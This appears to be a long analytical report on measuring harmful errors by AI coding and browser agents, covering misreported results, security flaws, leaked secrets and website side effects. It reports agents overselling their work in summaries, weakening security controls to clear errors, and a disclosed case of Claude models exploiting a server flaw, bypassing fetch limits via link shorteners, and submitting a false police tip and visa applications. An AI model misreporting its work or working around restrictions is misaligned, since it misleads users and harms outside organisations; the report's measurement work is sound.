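Anthropic's June 2026 system card reports dishonest summaries of code in 4.6 percent of cases for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2 percent for Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied (2026). These rates also appear to come from a test. Transluce's study of real sessions found that Sonnet 4.6 oversold its work in 39.6 percent of them. The two Sonnet 4.6 figures can't be used to confirm each other, because one is a share of sessions and the other is a share of test cases.

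### How misreports hide other errors

A user who reads that everything went well has less reason to look for damage. Misreports therefore lower every other measured error rate that depends on users noticing a problem, including rates based on complaints, incident reports or corrections in the chat.

Suppose an agent makes 100 harmful errors in a month, and users notice 80 percent of the errors it reports honestly but 20 percent of those it falsely reports as successes. If the agent misreports 25 errors, users notice 60 of the other 75 and 5 of the misreported ones, for a total of 65. If a new version makes the same number of errors but misreports 50, users notice 40 of the honestly reported errors and 10 of the misreported ones, for a total of 50. The error rate measured from what users notice falls by 23 percent, although the agent is just as harmful and less honest.

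The same effect can make the more error-prone of two agents look more reliable. With those figures, an agent that made 100 errors and admitted them all would draw 80 complaints, while one that made 150 and covered them all up would draw 30.

Misreports seem to accompany other errors. In Tang and colleagues' data, faulty code and misreports occurred in the same session 20 percent more often than expected by chance. The true association could be stronger, because a developer who believed a false report might not have complained about either the code or the report.

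A misreport that the user catches has the opposite effect, because it gives them something else to complain about. The total number of complaints can therefore rise while complaints about deleted files or broken code fall.

Detectors that check tool results avoid most of this problem, because a destructive command appears in the trace whether or not the user believes the agent's final message. Some errors can't be confirmed from a trace. To estimate how many of these users don't report, a company could take a random sample of sessions that ended with a report of success and no complaint, then rerun the tests and inspect the affected files or databases.

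## How often coding agents create security holes

Security holes are harder to count than deleted files because a hole can sit in working code for years before anyone notices it. Nearly all published figures count flaws rather than break-ins, and the evidence from real use conflicts. In one collection of coding sessions, code that agents wrote almost alone had about four times as many security warnings per line as human-written code. In a larger study, agents' changes were less likely than people's to contain a warning sign.

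### Flawed code and unsafe actions

Some security holes are mistakes in the code an agent writes. In the online shop, the agent might add a page that lets anyone view any customer's order (a missing access check). Or it might write code that treats text typed by a visitor as part of a database command (an injection flaw).

An agent can also create a hole by what it does while the code itself is fine. It might save a password in the project's public history, open a storage folder to the whole internet, or install an unsafe package, which is ready-made code from a public registry. Different records reveal these mistakes:

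| Mistake | Record that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Missing access check or injection flaw | A scan of the project's code, or a vulnerability database if someone reports the flaw |
| Password saved with the code | A scan of the project's history, including old versions |
| Storage opened to the public, or permissions loosened | The cloud provider's log |
| Package with a known vulnerability | The project's package list, checked against published warnings |
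| Malicious or nonexistent package | The agent's trace and the registry's records |

Cloud logs, like database logs, may not show whether an agent or its developer made a change, because the two usually share an account.

### Scanner findings in agent and human code

Baumann and colleagues compared agent and human code within SWE-chat. They ran Semgrep, a scanner that looks for known risky patterns, on the project before and after each commit (a saved set of changes) and counted the findings that appeared or disappeared in the changed files.

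| Who wrote the committed code | New findings per 1,000 added lines | Findings fixed per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Human and agent | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Agent (more than 99%) | 0.47 | 0.08 |

The rate for agent code is 3.8 times the human rate. However, a single rule produced 33 percent of all new findings. It flags automated jobs that identify an outside script by a label, which the script's owner could later attach to different code. This weakness is real, but it isn't in the app itself. If agents set up such jobs more often than people do, that explains part of the gap.

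The human rate may also be too low. The rate across all three groups is 0.13, barely above the human rate. If that figure pools all the lines, agent-only commits account for at most about 6 percent of them, although they come from 41 percent of sessions. In that case, the human commits must be very large. Some may include copied libraries or generated files, which add thousands of lines that rarely trigger a warning.

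*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found the opposite using a different unit, the pull request, a proposed change that a project's owners can accept or refuse. The study covers 33,596 pull requests from five agents and 4,027 from people, dated December 2024 to July 2025. Among the 8,933 with code in the three languages analyzed, 2.9 percent of the agents' pull requests contained at least one risky pattern, compared with 4.6 percent of people's, but the difference per line of code was negligible.

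The rates varied a lot between agents. Claude Code's was 9.5 percent, about twice the human rate, but that is only 23 of 241 pull requests. Its pull requests also had a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people's, so each had more code that could contain a risky pattern.

Several differences could explain why the two studies' results differ. Most SWE-chat sessions come from Claude Code, while most of the pull requests in Kraishan's study come from OpenAI's Codex. The projects in Kraishan's study all had more than 100 stars (a measure of popularity on GitHub), and their owners may assign agents small, well-specified jobs. Kraishan's comparison of agents with humans is also only partly matched, because 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from the same projects as the human ones and the rest came from other projects.

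The detectors also differ. Kraishan searched for eight kinds of risky text. An early version of one pattern wrongly flagged ordinary import lines, which inflated that category's count about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it. None of the eight patterns covers missing access checks, which are hard to find by matching text because the flaw is the absence of code.

Other figures lack the context needed to compare AI-written code with human-written code. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) attributes more than 75 percent of the vulnerabilities in its sample to people. The rest would be a high share for AI if it wrote 5 percent of the code, but a low share if it wrote half. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) found no identifiable flaw in 87.9 percent of 7,703 files labeled as AI-written. But ChatGPT produced most of those files, and, as *What is the Difference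 Between Me and You?* (2026) points out, the study has no human-written versions of the same functions.

Laboratory tests find much higher failure rates. The security vendor Veracode tested more than 100 models, and their code passed 56 percent of the time (Constantin, 2026, *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*). Like other staged tests, this one doesn't measure the failure rate in real use.

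### An audit of 200 live apps

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) looked for flaws that an outsider could exploit. They collected 9,041 public projects in which Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds apps from descriptions, had made the first commit and at least 90 percent of the commits and lines. They then randomly picked 200 of the 984 projects that were web apps with a working public address.

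Four automated audits of each app produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and removing flaws that agents hadn't introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced each candidate through the code and tried a harmless test on the live site, leaving 1,287. Two of the researchers separately checked these and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

At least one security flaw appeared in 91 percent of the apps studied, and 66 percent of the flaws were rated high or critical. The most common problem, missing or incomplete access checks, affected 64 percent of the apps. One app let users log in without checking their passwords because the agent had left that step for later and never returned to it. In 100 cases, an agent had fixed a visible error by weakening a security control.

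The audit probably missed few affected apps. Two outside researchers examined 20 projects without seeing the audit's results and found no additional flaws. By the rule of three, the audit could still have missed flaws in up to 15 percent of projects.

The 91 percent figure is strong evidence that people put agent-built apps online with serious security holes in them. It doesn't show that agents write less secure apps than people do, because Deng and colleagues audited no human-written ones. They also chose projects with almost no human code, so the result doesn't apply to teams that carefully review an agent's work.

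### Passwords in commits

The largest counts of leaked secrets, such as passwords and API keys, come from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding them. It scanned 1.94 billion public commits from 2025 and reports that 3.2 percent of commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5 percent of all commits. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) classes GitGuardian's earlier counts as a vendor's measurement, separate from peer-reviewed research.

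The company's figures aren't fully consistent. Dividing the 28.65 million new secrets it found by 1.94 billion commits gives 1.5 percent, so the baseline seems to be the number of secrets per 100 commits, not the share of commits with a secret. The two measures differ because a single commit can contain dozens of secrets.

The 3.2 percent is harder to reconcile with GitGuardian's monthly rates for Claude Code, which peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December. A rate of 3.2 percent is 32 per 1,000, and a yearly average can't be higher than the highest month. December alone had 2.16 million of the roughly 7.8 million Claude Code commits, so even if every other month had matched the peak, the yearly rate would be about 26 per 1,000, or about 1.8 times the overall rate rather than 2.1 times. GitGuardian may have used different definitions for the two figures.

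Claude Code's commits also had about twice as many lines as human ones from April onward, though this difference had disappeared by the end of the year. When commits are twice as long, a doubled leak rate per commit means roughly the same leak rate per line.

By December, Claude Code's rate matched the human rate. GitGuardian links the fall to the September release of a better model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. But monthly commits had grown from 22 in January to more than two million in December, so the people using the tool had also changed.

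Kraishan's results on passwords are better for agents. Text that looked like a hard-coded credential appeared in 0.9 percent of the agents' pull requests and 2.2 percent of people's. Claude Code again had the highest rate of the five agents, at 3.3 percent, or about eight pull requests. The combined evidence suggests that Claude Code leaked secrets more often per change than people did in mid-2025. It doesn't support the claim that agents in general leak more, or that Claude Code still does.

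It is also unclear who is responsible for a leak. As GitGuardian notes, developers decide what to publish, and they can override a warning or ask the agent to include a key. Deng and colleagues found a project where the agent followed directions in an instruction file to put a secret key in the code, disguised with a simple letter-shifting cipher.

### Unsafe packages and loose permissions

Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, checked packages that agents and people added or updated in 2,807 popular projects. They counted a chosen version as unsafe if it already had a published vulnerability when the pull request was opened.

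| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Unsafe versions chosen | 924 | 659 |
| Unsafe choices per 100 packages | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Unsafe choices per 100 pull requests | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| Vulnerable versions removed or replaced | 826 | 1,975 |

Agents chose an unsafe version about 1.5 times as often per package as people did. But people changed far more packages in each pull request, so people made 3.6 times as many unsafe choices per pull request as agents did. For 87 percent of the agents' unsafe choices, a patched version already existed.

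People also fixed many more vulnerabilities than they introduced, while agents introduced slightly more than they fixed. Singla and colleagues don't know whether the two groups had similar tasks, so this difference may reflect the tasks more than skill. For example, updating old packages fixes a lot of vulnerabilities, and few agents may have been given that job.

The agents' unsafe choices may also be concentrated in a few pull requests. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found new packages in only 1.3 percent of 26,760 agent pull requests from the same source, yet Singla and colleagues counted about 24,000 additions by agents. Either the two studies define a new package differently, or a few pull requests added very large numbers of them. If the latter is true, the 2.5 percent figure is based on far fewer than 37,574 independent decisions.

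This method can't give a rate for malicious or invented packages, because a new malicious package has no published warning yet and an invented one has no versions to look up. Counting them would require the install commands from agents' traces and the registry's record of which names existed on the day each command ran.

Measuring how often agents open storage to the public or loosen permissions would require cloud logs, which providers and their customers keep private. The audit of live apps is a partial substitute, and it found insecure settings in 36.5 percent of apps. Deng and colleagues also cite a published vulnerability in sites built with Lovable, where weak database access rules let strangers read users' data. An audit finds only the settings that are still wrong on the day of the test, so it misses a folder that an agent opened to the public for a week and then closed, even though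 someone may have copied the contents.

### From 1,000 findings to one break-in

A flaw harms someone only if it gets through several stages. In this invented example, a company scans the code its agents wrote over a year and gets 1,000 findings.

| Stage | Remaining | Why the others dropped out | Record needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner findings | 1,000 | | Scan of the code |
| Real flaws in the written code | 400 | Duplicates and false alarms | Review by a person |
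| Merged into the main version | 300 | Reviewers refused or repaired the change | Project history |
| Deployed | 120 | The code never went live | Release records |
| Reachable by an outsider | 40 | A login, a firewall or unused code stood in the way | Test of the live system |
| Exploited | 1 | Nobody attacked them | Server and cloud logs |

A company could truthfully report 1,000 findings, 40 reachable flaws or one break-in, depending on what it counts. The studies also measure different stages, and none measures exploitation. Kraishan's count includes pull requests that were never merged, Baumann and colleagues count findings in committed code, and Deng and colleagues count reachable flaws in live apps.

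The share of flaws that survives each stage can change even if the agent doesn't. If reviewers became overwhelmed and stopped only 20 of the 400 real flaws instead of 100, the company would merge 380 flaws instead of 300. If survival rates at the later stages stayed the same, it could expect 27 percent more break-ins, even though the scanner would still report 1,000 findings.

Leaked passwords skip most of these stages. Attackers can reach a password in a public commit as soon as the developer publishes it, even if nobody merges or deploys the code. The password can also keep working for years. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022 and found that more than 64 percent still worked in January 2026.

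The table also starts from the scanner's 1,000 findings. Attackers can still break in through a flaw the scanner overlooked, such as a missing access check, so these findings are not an upper limit on the company's risk.

### Published vulnerabilities traced to agents

Vulnerability databases cover the later stages because they list flaws found in released software. *Vibe Security Radar*, a tracker run by the Georgia Tech security lab SSLab, linked 78 published vulnerabilities to AI-written code between May 2025 and March 24, 2026. It had checked 46,831 advisories, which are public notices of such flaws.

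The tracker starts with the commit that fixed a vulnerability and traces the repaired lines back to the commits that introduced them. It then looks for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author line or an agent's email address, and uses a language model to judge whether that commit caused the flaw.

Only 24 percent of the 46,831 advisories have a known fix, so the tracker could trace at most about 11,200 of them. The 78 cases it found are 0.17 percent of all the advisories, which isn't the share of vulnerabilities that agents cause. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, the lab's Hanqing Zhao calls an earlier count of 74 a lower bound and says it shouldn't be read as a ratio. Zhao's example is OpenClaw, an AI assistant with more than 300 advisories. It appears to be largely agent-written, but the lab could confirm only about 20 cases because most signs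 of agent authorship are gone.

Tracing a vulnerability to the commit that introduced it is also unreliable. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) notes that tools that trace the history of the lines a fix changes have trouble finding the right commit. Missing access checks are especially hard to trace because the fix may only add lines, leaving no faulty line to follow back.

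The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. As with the yearly totals of incident databases, this doesn't show that the rate rose, because the amount of labeled agent code in use may also have grown.

### Deciding which code an agent wrote

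Every comparison in this section depends on labels identifying agent-written code, which are often missing. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to late 2025. Searching only for commits from the agent's own account, a common method, would have found 3.3 percent of them. Cursor and Windsurf, two code editors with built-in agents, left almost no trace in commits.

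Whether a study samples pull requests or commits also affects which agents it covers. Khosravani and Mockus found that Codex mostly appears in pull requests and Claude Code mostly in commits. This helps explain why Kraishan's sample has 21,799 pull requests from Codex and only 459 from Claude Code.

Unlabeled agent code usually ends up in the "human" group, which makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose agents create 4 flaws per 1,000 lines and people create 1. If agents wrote 30 percent of the code in the "human" group, that group's measured rate would be 1.9, and the gap would shrink from fourfold to about twofold. If agents were safer than people, the same mixing would make their advantage look smaller.

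Labeling whole commits can cause the opposite error, attributing a developer's mistake to the agent. If a developer types a password into a file and lets the agent commit it, the co-author line makes the mistake look like the agent's. SWE-chat is more precise because it records who wrote each line. Even so, whoever wrote a flawed line may not have caused the flaw, since a person can ask an agent for insecure code or type code that an agent suggested.

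Project-wide signs of agent use are even weaker evidence. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude's configuration files in 21,078 projects, but only 63.6 percent of those also had commits that they could attribute to Claude. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) searches for similar traces in commits linked to security advisories. Agents also help repair security holes, so a count of the holes they create doesn't measure their full effect on security.

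### Per line, per commit or per project

The audit of live apps shows how much the unit matters:

| Size of the app | Apps | Flaws per app | Flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 lines | 15 | 2.1 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 to 8,000 | 78 | 4.3 | 0.67 |
| 8,000 to 20,000 | 83 | 6.3 | 0.53 |
| More than 20,000 | 24 | 12.4 | 0.22 |

The largest apps have the most security flaws in total, even though they have the fewest per line of code. An attacker may need only one flaw to get in, so the number of reachable flaws in an app matters more to its users than the number per line.

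The number of flaws per line is a better measure for comparing how carefully agents and people write the same kind of code. But it favors wordy code, because an agent that writes 200 lines where 100 would do halves its rate with the same number of flaws. A rate per commit instead penalizes agents that commit their work in large batches.

Neither rate accounts for how agents change the amount of code written. Suppose a team used to write 100,000 lines a year with 0.2 flaws per 1,000 lines, or 20 flaws. With agents, it writes 300,000 lines at half that rate, or 30 flaws, so its customers are exposed to 50 percent more new flaws each year. Many small apps would not exist without an agent, so every flaw in them is an additional one. A study that publishes flaws per 1,000 lines should therefore also give the number of lines, projects and reachable flaws.

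## Errors by computer-use agents on other people's websites

When a coding agent damages a project, most of the evidence is in files and logs that the developer can open. A computer-use agent fills in forms, places orders and sends messages on other people's websites, so the effects of its mistakes are recorded in databases that neither the user nor the agent's maker can inspect. The websites' owners can inspect these databases, but may not know that an agent was involved.

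### From screenshot to click

The agent's software takes a screenshot of the browser, or extracts the page's text and structure, and sends this to the model with the user's instruction. The model returns one action, such as typing a word or clicking a point 640 pixels from the left and 412 from the top. The software carries out the action, waits for the page to respond and repeats the process.

Unlike most typed commands, a click at (640, 412) gives no indication of its effect. The same coordinates might be a "Next" button on one page and "Pay now" on the following one. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that the consequences of clicking even the same button can depend on whether the user is logged in, what happened earlier in the session, and what other services have changed in the meantime. If a banner loads just after the agent takes a screenshot and pushes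 the page down, the click may land on something that wasn't in the screenshot.

To judge a click, an investigator needs to know what the page looked like just before it. A screenshot leaves out anything further down the page. The page's underlying structure includes the labels but may not show the layout, such as which price was next to which product. Comparing the agent's clicks with a single correct sequence doesn't work either, because most goals can be reached by several legitimate routes.

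A click can also be right for the task and still do something the user never wanted. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) studies deceptive web pages where a saved setting or selected option adds an unrequested outcome to an ordinary click. It proposes a defense that predicts a click's consequence and, if necessary, changes the page first, for example by clearing a box. The defense has no access to the site's code, so its predictions rely on what the browser displays. An investigator who reads the trace later has even less information, because they can't scroll down or open a menu to check.

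### One purchase from both ends

Suppose the online shop from the earlier examples sells coffee. A customer asks a browser agent to buy one bag for under $20. The product page has "deliver every month" already selected, and the agent leaves it selected. Before paying, it asks the customer to confirm an $18 order, and the customer agrees. A month later a second bag arrives, and the customer cancels the subscription and gets a refund. The table shows what each party to this purchase would have.

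| Step | Agent's maker | Shop | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | "Buy one bag for under $20" | Nothing | Wrote it |
| The product page | A screenshot, perhaps without the delivery option | The page, if the shop keeps old versions | Nothing, unless watching |
| The request to confirm | The question and a yes | Nothing | A question that doesn't mention monthly delivery |
| The click on "Place order" | A click at a point on the screen | A monthly order from the customer's account | Nothing, unless watching |
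| The confirmation page | A screenshot, if the agent took one | The order number and next delivery date | Perhaps an email |
| The agent's final message | "I ordered one bag" | Nothing | The same message |
| The second charge | Nothing | A routine payment | A line on a card statement |
| The cancellation and refund | Nothing | Both, perhaps with a reason | Both |

The agent maker's log shows a purchase that was within budget, approved by the user and apparently successful. The shop's records show a customer who subscribed and then changed their mind. Neither record looks like an error on its own, so someone can find it only by comparing "one bag" in the maker's log with "monthly" in the shop's order.

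If an agent mistakenly buys a subscription, the customer will most likely complain to the shop rather than the agent's maker, because the shop took the money. The maker's count of complaints would then be too low even if every customer complained. The shop has no particular reason to ask whether an agent placed the order, and it earns money from subscriptions that customers forget about. If the customer never reads the card statement, the charges could continue for years without anyone counting the mistake.

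The confirmation prompt doesn't help much here because the customer approved the price but had no way to approve or refuse the monthly delivery. Logging the purchase as "confirmed by user" therefore overstates what the customer agreed to. A company that reports how often users confirm purchases should also report what the prompts contained.

### The October 2026 disclosure

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic described four kinds of action that Claude should not have taken on real websites and servers. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and found ways to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world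 impact. It did not name the organizations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

The best-documented case involves a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Anthropic had given a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in the site's tip form for one of the murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

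The police learned of this on October 7, 81 days after the tip was submitted, when Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes a government task force as saying that Anthropic discovered the various incidents in late September. If the police tip was one of them, Anthropic took about ten weeks to discover it and less than two more to report it.

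In a second case, a State Department official told Curi and colleagues that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and nobody had broken into its systems. Anthropic reported the applications on October 8, about five months after the first.

In both cases, Anthropic's records showed that a model had submitted the form, and the website's records showed what happened next. The police could not have identified this tip as Claude's from their own records, where it was one spam message among others, and Anthropic could not have learned from its transcript that the site had filed the tip as spam. An agent's maker therefore needs the websites' help to check a claim of "minimal impact". These two organizations did check, and their findings support the claim.

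The cases also show that the two sides can count errors very differently. The State Department received 20 false applications. If errors are counted by mistaken decisions, the 19 applications from August could be 19 errors, or one error if a single faulty task ran 19 times.

According to Fortune, Anthropic describes most of the behavior as persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The police tip doesn't fit this description well, because the form was open to the public and Claude seems to have faced no restriction. The model apparently treated a real form as a practice exercise. These two problems probably need different remedies, since a model trained to stop at restrictions could still send a false statement through an open form.

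All of these cases come from testing and internal use, so they don't give an error rate for customers. Few customers would ask an agent to make up a task on a random website and perform it. A customer's agent also has access to things that a test model may not, such as a saved credit card or an email account.

The number of such disclosures could now fall for reasons unrelated to how well agents behave. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This should protect other people's websites from its tests, but it also removes one of the few sources of public evidence. The number could instead rise because the White House task force told all AI companies that notifying affected organizations is "not optional", though Curi and colleagues note that it named no penalties.

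In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. That is 21 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 11 to 35 percent. Like the results of other staged tests, this percentage doesn't measure how often such errors happen in ordinary use, but it shows that effects on outsiders can be common when a task encourages intrusion and the model has internet access.

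### What success scores leave out

Researchers often test web agents by asking for a fact and comparing the answer with a stored one, but this check can go wrong on live websites. *WebFovea* (2026) sorted 100 such tasks by the agent's best result across all runs. The agent answered about 55 correctly. In 13 tasks the stored answer was out of date or used a different definition, and 16 sites couldn't be reached from the researchers' network. Only about 13 tasks involved an obstacle the agent couldn't handle or a wrong decision. Subtracting the correct answers from 100 would give a failure rate of about 45 percent, but most of those failures had little to do with the agent.

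*WebFovea* recommends storing each reference answer with a dated screenshot as evidence. Dated screenshots would also help in counting harmful errors, because a shop may remove a misleading option before anyone investigates the order.

A correct answer also doesn't show that the agent made no unwanted changes. An agent that subscribes the user to a newsletter while looking for a phone number still gets full marks if the number is right. Tests that require the agent to change something can miss unwanted changes too. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) used automatic checks that confirmed the requested change but did not look for others. In one run, an agent created two problem reports when the task called for one, and it passed because a matching report existed.

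The study reviewed 5,825 test runs on business software, checking every request that could have changed something. The models rarely made changes that the task hadn't asked for. In the clearest example, the task was only to read an access token, but three of the four models tried to replace it. Replacing a token can cut off any program that still uses the old one.

These agents worked with typed commands and software tools, which is mostly a simpler setting than a public website with pop-ups and preselected options. Each task also ran in a single session on a single platform, and the researchers expect side effects to matter more in harder tests. Counting changes can also obscure differences in their scale. In 12 tasks, the most frequent change by one type of agent was to create a script that runs on the server with the account's full privileges. Such a script counts as one change but can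 alter many records.

To detect unwanted changes, a test has to check that nothing changed except what the task required. Researchers can do this on a copy of a website that they run themselves. On a live site, they could use their own accounts and compare the orders, subscriptions, saved addresses and sent messages before and after each run. That would reveal the monthly coffee order but miss anything that doesn't appear in the account, such as an anonymous tip.

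### Matching submissions with the websites' records

To measure an error rate in real use, an agent's maker could start by counting submissions that change something on a website, such as an order, a message or a new setting. This is a better denominator than clicks, because most clicks only open pages. It is still broader than a count of irreversible actions, because many submissions can be undone.

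These submissions could be found by filtering for the type of request the browser sends, since browsers normally use GET requests to fetch a page and POST requests to submit a form. Anthropic's first filter in its search for security incidents, which looked for signs of internet access, would not help here because nearly all of a browser agent's traces contain them. But some sites use POST for a simple search, and some let a GET link cancel a subscription, so people would have to check a sample of what the filter kept and what it discarded.

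The maker would then draw a random sample of submissions, choosing riskier ones, such as payments and official forms, at a higher rate. For each sampled submission, it would compare the instruction with the trace and ask the website's operator what the site recorded and what happened afterwards.

In an example with invented figures, the maker samples 2,000 of its users' purchases and, with the users' permission, sends each shop the order number and time. The shops find 1,600 of the orders. Reviewers who read only the traces of those 1,600 purchases identify 16 errors. The shops report that customers canceled or returned 128 of the orders. The maker asks those customers why and learns that the agent made a mistake in 24 cases.

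The 128 purchases are 8 percent of the total, but that isn't an error rate, because people also return things they chose themselves. The two lists of errors are more useful. If eight errors appear on both, the maker knows of 32 separate errors, or 2 percent of purchases. It can also estimate how many it missed:

estimated total = (errors found in traces × errors found through shops) / errors on both lists = (16 × 24) / 8 = 48

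The reviewers found 8 of the 24 errors that came to light through the shops, or one in three. If they also found one in three of all the errors, the 16 they found would put the total at 48, or 3 percent of purchases. Because only eight errors were found both ways, any total from 32 to about 62 is plausible even if that assumption holds.

This method, which biologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the two lists are independent, but here they probably aren't. The reviewer and the customer can both easily notice when an agent buys the wrong product, but both may miss a hidden subscription. Errors that both tend to miss would make the true total higher than 48.

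The 400 purchases that no shop matched add further uncertainty, because shops with misleading pages may be the least willing to cooperate. If 10 percent of the unmatched purchases were errors, the rate for the whole sample would be 4.4 percent instead of 3 percent. The maker should therefore publish the share of submissions it was able to match.

Other submissions need a different follow-up. A message sent to the wrong person won't lead to a refund, but the user may send a correction. For official forms, the office could report whether it accepted, rejected or ignored the submission. A follow-up that ended after 30 days would miss the second coffee charge, so the maker would have to keep the traces for longer than that.

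Few shops would take part just to help an AI company measure its errors, but they might if mistaken orders were costing them money. Large shops could automate their part by accepting an order number and returning only a code, such as "delivered", "canceled" or "duplicate". The AI company would learn nothing else about the customer's account, and the shop would not receive the conversation.

Even without the shop's cooperation, the agent could return to the order page after a month, with the user's permission, and read the order's status. This would catch the subscription, but the agent could click on something by mistake during the extra session, and the check works only on sites where the user has an account.

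### Telling websites that an agent is acting

Websites could do much of this counting themselves if they knew which submissions came from agents. A shop could compare refund rates for orders placed by agents and by people, and report specific mistakes to the agent's maker. At present, it may have to guess which orders came from agents. A maker can publish the network addresses used by agents that run in its data center, but an agent that runs in the customer's own browser uses the customer's connection and login, so its requests look much like the customer's own.

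The simplest form of identification is a line of text in each request that names the software. Browsers already send one, but any program can copy another program's name. A digital signature is much harder to fake. The maker signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a matching key the maker has published. A valid signature proves that the request came from that maker's software, but not that the user wanted the action, so it would not have prevented the coffee subscription.

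Measuring errors would also require the signed request to include a random reference number. The website's operators could quote this number when reporting a problem, and the maker could use it to look up the trace. In the Philadelphia case, the operators of the tip site could have contacted Anthropic within days if someone had looked at the label on a tip already marked as spam.

Such labels raise serious objections. Websites could use them to block agents, charge them higher prices or steer them to worse offers. A customer may reasonably argue that an agent acting on their instructions is no different from a browser, and that the shop has no right to know which one placed the order. People who can't easily use a mouse or read a screen have an even stronger objection, because the label could reveal a disability.

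Labels could also concentrate the market. If websites accepted signatures from only five large companies, they would block a small developer's agent even if it made fewer errors. Dishonest operators would leave the label off, so the disadvantages of being identified would fall mainly on honest ones.

Blocking labeled agents could cause some of the errors that labels are supposed to reveal. Most of the behavior that Anthropic disclosed involved a model working around a restriction. If websites blocked labeled agents, some agents might look for another way in, and a study based on labels would miss the sessions in which they succeeded.

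Some of these problems would be smaller if agents identified themselves only when they submitted something. Using a new reference number for each submission would keep websites from linking a customer's purchases through the label. Websites could still refuse the submission, so this compromise doesn't settle who may use an agent where. But it would give both sides a way to refer to the same order, which the coffee shop and the agent's maker lack in the example.

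## Rejections, interruptions and reverted code as early signals

Serious errors are so rare that a company may need months of data to notice a change in their rate. Users reject commands, interrupt agents and undo the agents' work every day, so a company can notice changes in the rates of these events much sooner. Such an event is a leading indicator if its rate rises and falls with the rate of serious errors. No published study appears to have shown this for any of the signals discussed here, and all of them can change for reasons unrelated to an agent's errors.

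### From permission prompt to rollback

The table lists the signals in the order in which they can arise as an agent's work moves toward customers.

| Signal | Cost of collecting it | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Denied permission | Low, since the agent's software logs it | A strict policy, or a user who prefers to run the command by hand |
| Interruption | Low, for the same reason | A slow agent, or a user who has seen enough |
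| Pushback (a message that corrects or rejects the agent's work) | Moderate, since someone has to store and classify conversations | New requirements, or a matter of taste |
| Undo | Low for an undo button, high if the user edits the files directly | Trying out an idea |
| Rejected pull request | Low to count, high to explain | A duplicate, or an owner who never replied |
| Revert after merging | Low if the developer labels it, high if not | A change of plan |
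| Rollback after release | High for outsiders, since release records are usually private | A server fault, or a cautious release policy |

Later signals are closer to real harm. A refused command has done no damage, while a rollback often means customers already had a problem. But later signals are also rarer and slower to arrive, which makes them less useful as warnings.

Finding out why a rejection, interruption or revert happened can take far longer than counting it. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, spent about 100 hours working out why project owners had closed 326 pull requests, or about 18 minutes on each.

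### Denied permissions

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 3 percent of permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. A combined count of rejections would depend mostly on how often the agent presented a plan.

Denials can also fall while the danger stays the same. In Anthropic's trial with 1,053 paid testers, the organizers replaced one permission prompt per session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17 percent of these requests early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anyone tracking only denials would have seen them fall by about 70 percent and might have concluded that the agent had become safer.

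Product changes can change what a denial means. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans have by default used an automated check that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. A blocked agent usually tries another way to reach the same goal, so one forbidden goal can lead to several denials. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

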